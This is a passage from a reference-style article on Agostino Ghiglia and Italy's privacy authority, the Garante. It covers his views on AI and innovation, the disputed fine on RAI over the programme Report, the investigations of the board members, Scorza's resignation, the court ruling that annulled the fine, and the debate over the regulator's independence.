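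He has made fewer requests to lawmakers. In March 2021, eight months after his election, he appealed to Parliament for more staff and said that the authority was at risk of collapse. In July 2024 he told Key4biz that the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, regulates generative AI "thanks to us". If "us" means the Garante, he was claiming too much. EU governments had already put rules for general-purpose AI into their draft in December 2022, almost four months before the ChatGPT ban, although the ban may have added to the pressure. He was one of the three members present on 14 July 2026, when the board adopted Garante Privacy's *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026), an opinion on the decree that adapts Italian law to the AI Act. Because the opinion is the board's, it isn't evidence of his own view.

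Ghiglia usually talks as if privacy and new technology can advance together. He said so about electric vehicles in February 2023, and at a conference in July 2022 he said that we should humanise technology and not the other way round. In *Convegno "Il Metaverso tra utopie e distopie"*, he compared discussing the metaverse with discussing the internet in the 1970s, saying that some predictions had failed but the internet had still brought revolutionary innovations. His optimism may be unsurprising, since he used to sell IT services. The Garante took a similar collective position during the ChatGPT ban, when it said that it did not intend to put a brake on AI development. These remarks leave open whether privacy or innovation should give way when a product depends on data that its maker has no right to use.

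Stanzione talks about AI in broader terms than Ghiglia. In July 2026 he called it a "new infrastructure of power" and the main ground of geopolitical competition, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. He argued that democracies are at a disadvantage in information warfare because they cannot allow the algorithmic manipulation of information without betraying themselves. Stanzione's (2024) *Memoria del Presidente del Garante per la protezione dei dati personali* told a Chamber committee that generative AI could replace people in some functions because it simulates human reasoning. Six weeks before the ChatGPT ban, Cerrina Feroni (2023), in *Intelligenza artificiale e ruolo della protezione dei dati personali*, called AI an anthropological and philosophical challenge as well as a technical one. Ghiglia's examples are closer to the daily work of an office or a hospital, partly because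 most of his remarks were for conferences and the technology press, while Stanzione was addressing Parliament as president.

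## The fine on Report, the investigations and the dispute over independence

The dispute over the board's independence began with the television programme Report. On 23 October 2025 the board fined RAI, Italy's public broadcaster, 150,000 euros because the programme had aired a private telephone conversation between Gennaro Sangiuliano, a former culture minister, and his wife, the journalist Federica Corsini. Within three weeks the opposition parties wanted all four board members to resign, and by mid-January prosecutors were investigating all four.

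### The recording and the fine

The conversation took place on 9 August 2024, while Sangiuliano was still in Giorgia Meloni's government. His ministry was preparing to appoint as a consultant a woman with whom he had been in a relationship. *La tutela dei dati personali tra diritto di cronaca e giornalismo d'inchiesta* (Maurelli, 2026) recounts that Corsini told him to revoke any post he had given the woman and threatened to take the matter to his chief of staff herself. Sangiuliano messaged the chief of staff the same day to suspend the appointment. In September he told a television interviewer that he had stopped it because of a personal and professional conflict of interest. Report broadcast excerpts of the recording on 8 December 2024, and the couple complained to the Garante that day.

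RAI argued that the recording showed family pressure shaping a minister's decision, and that viewers needed to hear the tone of Corsini's demands to judge their effect. Italian privacy rules let journalists disclose private details only if these are indispensable to a story of public interest, and in the board's view RAI had confused "indispensable" with "useful". The board considered airing the audio an editorial choice that Report could have avoided. It also cited the constitutional protection of private communications and a 2003 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, *Craxi v. Italy*, against publishing strictly private conversations, even those of public figures. Besides the fine, it banned RAI from using the audio again, including in its online archive.

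*The Italian data protection has mandatory time limits*, a note by the law firm Legance, calls the fine one of the highest ever imposed on publishers over journalism. Sangiuliano still thought it was too low and said he would have asked for 1.5 million. At the meeting where it imposed the fine, the board also rejected his complaint against several newspapers, according to LaPresse's *Sangiuliano case privacy authority sanctions Rai for Report programme* (2025).

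### The visit to Fratelli d'Italia

Three days after the fine, Report opened its new season with footage of Ghiglia entering the headquarters of FdI, his former party, in Via della Scrofa in Rome the day before the board's decision. The programme alleged that he had met Arianna Meloni, the prime minister's sister and a leading figure in the party, and that she had wanted to persuade him to vote for a heavy fine. Ghiglia replied that he had gone to see Italo Bocchino, editor of the newspaper *Il Secolo d'Italia*, on editorial business, and had only greeted Meloni (Pace, 2025, *Controversy over the Garante della Privacy*).

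For its next episode, on 2 November, Report had messages from Ghiglia to his secretary, including one that read "Tomorrow I go to Arianna's". Ghiglia sent the programme a formal notice demanding that it remove the material from social media and not broadcast it. He said someone had obtained it by violating his private correspondence, and his lawyers would look into possible crimes. Ranucci denied any theft or computer intrusion and called the notice an attempt to gag the programme, according to L'Unione Sarda's *Investigation into the Privacy Guarantor, Ghiglia warns Report against broadcasting*. Ghiglia answered that Report had stalked him and that the emails belonged to a public authority, but Report still broadcast the episode.

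Ghiglia never denied the visit itself. The message suggests that he already expected to see Arianna Meloni when he set out, which is hard to reconcile with a chance greeting, although "Arianna's" could also be shorthand for the party's offices. The message does not show what they talked about, or that she asked him for anything.

It is also not clear that the visit could have changed the outcome. The case had been open for more than ten months, and Ghiglia had one vote in four. The board can accept, change or reject what its staff propose, but the public sees only the final decision, as Progetto Winston Smith points out. Publishing the staff's proposal would largely refute Report's theory if they had recommended the same fine before 22 October, but would make the theory much stronger if they had recommended something milder. Ghiglia visited the headquarters of the prime minister's party on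 the eve of a decision about one of her former ministers, which was bound to raise doubts about his independence whatever the reason for his visit.

### Meta's glasses and the calls to resign

On 9 November Report widened its attack to the whole board. The allegation involving the most money concerned Ray-Ban Stories, the first smart glasses sold by Meta, the owner of Facebook. The Garante had opened a case that could have led to a fine of 44 million euros, according to *Independence as Immunity* (2026), an essay by Pietro Paolo Gilardino on Verfassungsblog. The Garante then cut the amount drastically, and the entire sanction eventually lapsed because the procedure had allegedly overrun its time limit. Report suggested that the state had lost tens of millions of euros.

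The programme also pointed to Scorza's former law firm, E-Lex, whose clients included about a dozen organisations with cases before the Garante. It questioned Stanzione's links with the family of Sangiuliano's lawyers. Stanzione called the accusations "totally unfounded" and said nobody would resign, Il Sole 24 Ore reported.

Three opposition parties wanted the board replaced: the PD, M5S and the Greens and Left Alliance, according to QdNapoli. Elly Schlein, the PD's leader, said that Report had uncovered opaque management, conflicts of interest and a board too open to political influence, and that citizens would not trust the authority again without a fresh start. Giorgia Meloni replied that Parliament elects the authority, that the government cannot replace the board, and that only its members could decide to step down. Giuseppe Conte, the M5S leader, called this hypocritical, saying she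 had exchanged text messages with Ghiglia when she led FdI in opposition. Even Ranucci accepted that Meloni's answer was institutionally correct.

Ghiglia saw "no reason" to step down. In remarks quoted by Gagliardi, he told the politicians to decide whether the Garante was independent, and said that if it was, it did not take their suggestions. Scorza was less firm. He raised the possibility of leaving, said the choice for now was to stay, and then said he was certain the board would complete its term.

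### The hunt for the leak

Secretary general Angelo Fanizza, an administrative judge appointed only in October, was the first senior person to leave. On 4 November, two days after Report broadcast Ghiglia's messages, Fanizza asked the head of the IT department to urgently extract employees' emails and records of their remote access and use of shared folders. The head of IT security told the staff that the request was unlawful. A staff assembly then unanimously demanded that the entire board resign, and Fanizza resigned that evening. Luigi Montuori, a manager at the authority, replaced him.

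The board declared that it had nothing to do with the request. Report answered with a recording of Fanizza telling employees that he had not acted on his own initiative. Ghiglia then gave a fuller explanation, which Il Sole 24 Ore's *Privacy Guarantor, Ghiglia* (2025) quotes at length. He said, "I never asked Fanizza for any wrongdoing." He explained that the board had told Fanizza to investigate the leak, but only by lawful means, and that it learned of his letter during the meeting with the staff.

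The two accounts are compatible, since Fanizza could have had a mandate to find the source and still have chosen the method himself. But the board's first statement denied only that it was involved in the letter. Employees who heard this and did not know about the mandate had good reason to feel misled when the recording came out. Ghiglia said that staff who received such a letter might well suspect the board.

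At the end of November, the programme Report and the newspaper *Il Fatto Quotidiano* said that all four board members had entered the authority's offices on 1 November with outsiders who stayed all night. Garante Privacy (2025) denied this outright. It said that only Scorza had gone in, alone, for a few minutes around eleven in the morning, that he could prove it, and that no member had authorised a "clean-up operation".

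### The searches of January 2026

On 15 January 2026 the Guardia di Finanza, Italy's financial police, searched the Garante's offices on behalf of the Rome prosecutors. They seized phones and computers, according to L'Unione Sarda's *Finance, searches at the headquarters of the Privacy Guarantor*. Stanzione, Cerrina Feroni, Ghiglia and Scorza were all under investigation for alleged embezzlement and corruption. Being under investigation means that prosecutors have entered a person in the register of suspects, which is not a charge.

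Cimmarusti, in *Searches at the Garante della Privacy*, sets out the allegations. Those that concern Ghiglia are the ones prosecutors make against the four members jointly:

- they claimed reimbursement for expenses that had nothing to do with their office, for a total that investigators had yet to work out;
- they misused an official car, a Citroën C5X;
- they let the airline Ita Airways off with at most a purely formal sanction for irregularities in its handling of data, and received executive-class loyalty cards worth 6,000 euros each.

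The file also covers his colleagues. Investigators were looking at the rent on Stanzione's flat in Rome, which had apparently risen from 2,900 to 3,700 euros a month, and at a nearby guesthouse belonging to his daughters' company. Ita's data protection officer in 2022 and 2023 came from E-Lex, where Scorza's wife was still a partner.

Stanzione told reporters that he was calm. Ghiglia's recorded denials date from the autumn, before the searches, and do not cover the claims about the car or the airline cards. In November he said that the members would defend themselves "in the appropriate fora".

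Ranucci wrote in a post that the inquiry also covered the missing Meta fine, according to Prima Pagina News (2026). The allegations that Cimmarusti quotes from the file don't mention Meta, so the post is weak evidence that prosecutors suspect a crime in the Meta case.

The investigation was still open in November 2026. An extract from *Corriere della Sera* in Zazoom's *Garante della privacy si apre il caso sulla proposta di aumento* (2026) says all four, including former member Scorza, are under investigation for corruption and embezzlement. The same article reports a new row over proposed pay rises of up to 50,000 euros at the authority. It is unclear who proposed them or whether anyone approved them.

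### Scorza's resignation

Scorza resigned within two weeks of the searches. In his statement in *#cosedaexgarante*, he wrote that he was certain he bore no responsibility for what prosecutors alleged, and that he found the outcome unjust. He left because the authority needed people to trust it. In his view, a privacy regulator has to be credible as well as powerful, and the public has to see that it is. He admitted he had said the opposite until the day before.

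Scorza did not blame the journalists or the prosecutors, and called both investigations useful to democracy. He objected that they could so badly damage an independent authority before anyone had established what its members had done. He blamed this on sensational coverage, social media algorithms and attention-seeking politicians. He resigned, as critics had demanded, but rejected their accusations, and his three colleagues stayed in office.

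### The Rome court annuls the fine

On 22 January, a week after the searches, the court in Rome annulled the fine on RAI and the ban on using the audio. The judge treated Report's work as investigative journalism, which Italian courts allow more freedom than routine news. The conversation concerned a marriage, but it also bore on whether private matters had influenced a public appointment. The judge also accepted RAI's point about tone and considered the audio indispensable. Hearing Corsini's voice let viewers decide for themselves whether her words were forceful enough to move a minister, and whether his public explanation was credible. A journalist's summary might have left them suspecting a biased reconstruction.

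The judge also ruled, on procedural grounds, that the Garante had acted too late. Its own 2019 regulation sets limits of nine or twelve months for deciding complaints, and the court held that the power to punish lapses when the time runs out. The Garante had argued that its deadlines were not binding, citing an EU Court of Justice judgment on unfair commercial practices. The judge replied that anyone facing a penalty needs to know how long the authority has to impose it. The board had taken about ten and a half months, so the fine could have been late only if the limit was shorter than twelve months.

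The Garante said that it respected the ruling and reserved the right to consider an appeal to the Court of Cassation, according to LaPresse's *Sangiuliano case privacy guarantor on Report ruling we are considering an appeal* (2026). On 1 April Maurelli still described an appeal as undecided, and it remains unclear whether the Garante filed one. An appeal over the deadline was already less likely to succeed, because the Court of Cassation had upheld a binding twelve-month limit in a case about another RAI programme. It rejected appeals by the Garante and the League politician Armando Siri in that case, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *Siri case Report privacy guarantor sanction out of time* reports.

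Neither ground for the annulment concerned Ghiglia's visit, and a regulator can get the law wrong without taking orders from a party. The rulings on lateness also weaken the argument that the Meta case involved "silent corruption", Gilardino's term for officials letting a case expire as a favour to the company. That is possible, but the Garante also ran out of time against RAI, which it was trying to punish. Chronic slowness would explain all of these cases, so separate evidence would be needed to show that the delay over Meta was deliberate.

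### The expenses

In June 2026 the Court of Auditors, which can make officials repay public money, told the board's four members that their expenses had allegedly caused the state a loss of about 11,000 euros in 2021, according to Ottopagine's *Garante Privacy, la Corte dei conti indaga sulle spese del collegio* (2026). Many of their taxi receipts did not show the route or any link with official work. The auditors also questioned purchases by Stanzione at a well-known Roman butcher's shop. The taxi claims may involve Ghiglia, but the article doesn't break them down by member or quote a reply from him. The members had not yet submitted their defence, and the court had not reached a decision.

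The sum is small because it covers a single year, the last before the claim expired. Criminal investigators were examining 2021 to 2024, when the yearly cost of the board's activities reportedly rose by 46 per cent, or about 776,000 euros. They were looking at spending on luxury hotels, official dinners, laundry, fitness services and a 2023 trip to Japan that cost about 80,000 euros, nearly half of it for flights. Part of the increase would have happened under any board, because travel restrictions and remote work held spending down in 2021.

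A longer comparison partly avoids that problem. In *Le crescenti spese delle Autorità Amministrative Indipendenti*, Cottarelli and Ferraro (2026) found that the Garante's total spending grew by 66 per cent between 2019 and 2024. This was the largest increase among Italy's independent authorities, whose combined spending grew by 43 per cent. However, the Garante's total covers the whole authority, and most of it is unrelated to the four board members' spending on taxis and hotels.

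Before its first broadcasts, Report had asked for detailed records of the expenses of the president, the board and the secretary general from September 2020 to June 2025, a request it later narrowed to 2024. The Garante handed over only aggregate tables. In June 2026 the regional administrative court ordered it to release the detailed accounts for 2024, including credit card statements, because totals don't let the public see how officials use public money. The court refused the programme's three other requests, as Punto Informatico's *Report può vedere le spese del Garante della privacy* explains. The Garante said the ruling confirmed it had acted correctly on three of the four points, and that it might appeal on the fourth.

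### A board of three

The board kept working after Scorza left. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 29 gennaio 2026* (2026) and *Provvedimento del 24 febbraio 2026* (2026) both list Stanzione, Cerrina Feroni and Ghiglia as present. On 2 July Stanzione told Parliament it urgently needed to elect a fourth member, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Privacy*. Parliament had apparently still not done so in November, when a social media post quoted by Zazoom listed the Garante among bodies with stalled appointments.

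Such delays are common. Becchi (2026), in *I ritardi nelle nomine alle autorità indipendenti*, counted thirteen late renewals at nine Italian authorities since 2014, with an average wait of more than eight months. The count excludes replacements for members who resign. The governing parties could also take Scorza's seat, which had gone to M5S's candidate, because the limited vote doesn't protect a minority when only one seat is vacant.

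### Independence and accountability

Article 53 of the GDPR allows a member of a data protection authority to be dismissed only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions for the job. Gilardino argues in his essay that the independence this gives regulators can turn into immunity. The EU's Court of Justice has protected regulators from governments, he writes, but has done much less to protect the public from a regulator that misbehaves. He proposes a European ombudsman to examine the ethics and finances of national authorities without interfering in their privacy decisions. He also proposes compulsory reviews by other countries' regulators, with independent audits.

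The events in Rome support only part of this. Prosecutors searched the Garante's offices, auditors questioned its taxi receipts, one court annulled its fine on Report and another opened its accounts. Employees protested in public and were still in their jobs when the secretary general left. None of them needed the power to dismiss the board. Gilardino wrote six days after the searches, when no court had tested the allegations, yet at times treats them as proof of a systemic failure.

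His point about timing is stronger. The auditors reached the 2021 expenses just before the claim expired, and it took a lawsuit to get the 2024 accounts released. If any outside body routinely checked members for conflicts of interest, it had no visible effect in this affair. An ombudsman might have examined the visit to Via della Scrofa within weeks. A simpler rule requiring members to publish their meetings with parties and companies that have an interest in a pending case could also have helped. Neither reform would make it easier for a government to sack a regulator whose decisions it dislikes.

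Those who wanted the board to resign did not need to prove a crime. A privacy authority needs companies and ministries to accept its judgment, and by late November the Italian authority's own staff had unanimously lost confidence in its leaders. Ghiglia replied that an independent board cannot resign at politicians' demand. This is a good argument against forcing members out, but a less convincing reason for them not to leave voluntarily, as Scorza did. It also assumes that the board was independent, which Ghiglia's visit had put in doubt.

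One argument for staying is fairness, since no court had found against any of the four. Another is that if a hostile broadcast and an open investigation were enough to bring down a board, any company or party facing a large fine would have a reason to start a campaign. Parliament also took more than a year to elect this board and had not replaced Scorza months after he left. If all four had left in November 2025, as the opposition demanded, Italy could have spent most of 2026 without a working privacy regulator.

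The board's work since January shows that this practical objection is much weaker when only one person leaves. The argument has meanwhile become personal. In November 2025, Nicola Bernardi, president of the professional association Federprivacy, launched a poll about keeping politicians off the board. A former local delegate of the association accused him of campaigning for a seat himself. *Il Fatto Quotidiano*, in an extract carried by Zazoom's *Basta politici nel collegio del Garante?* (2026), reported that a "like" from Ghiglia had appeared during the quarrel and then disappeared.
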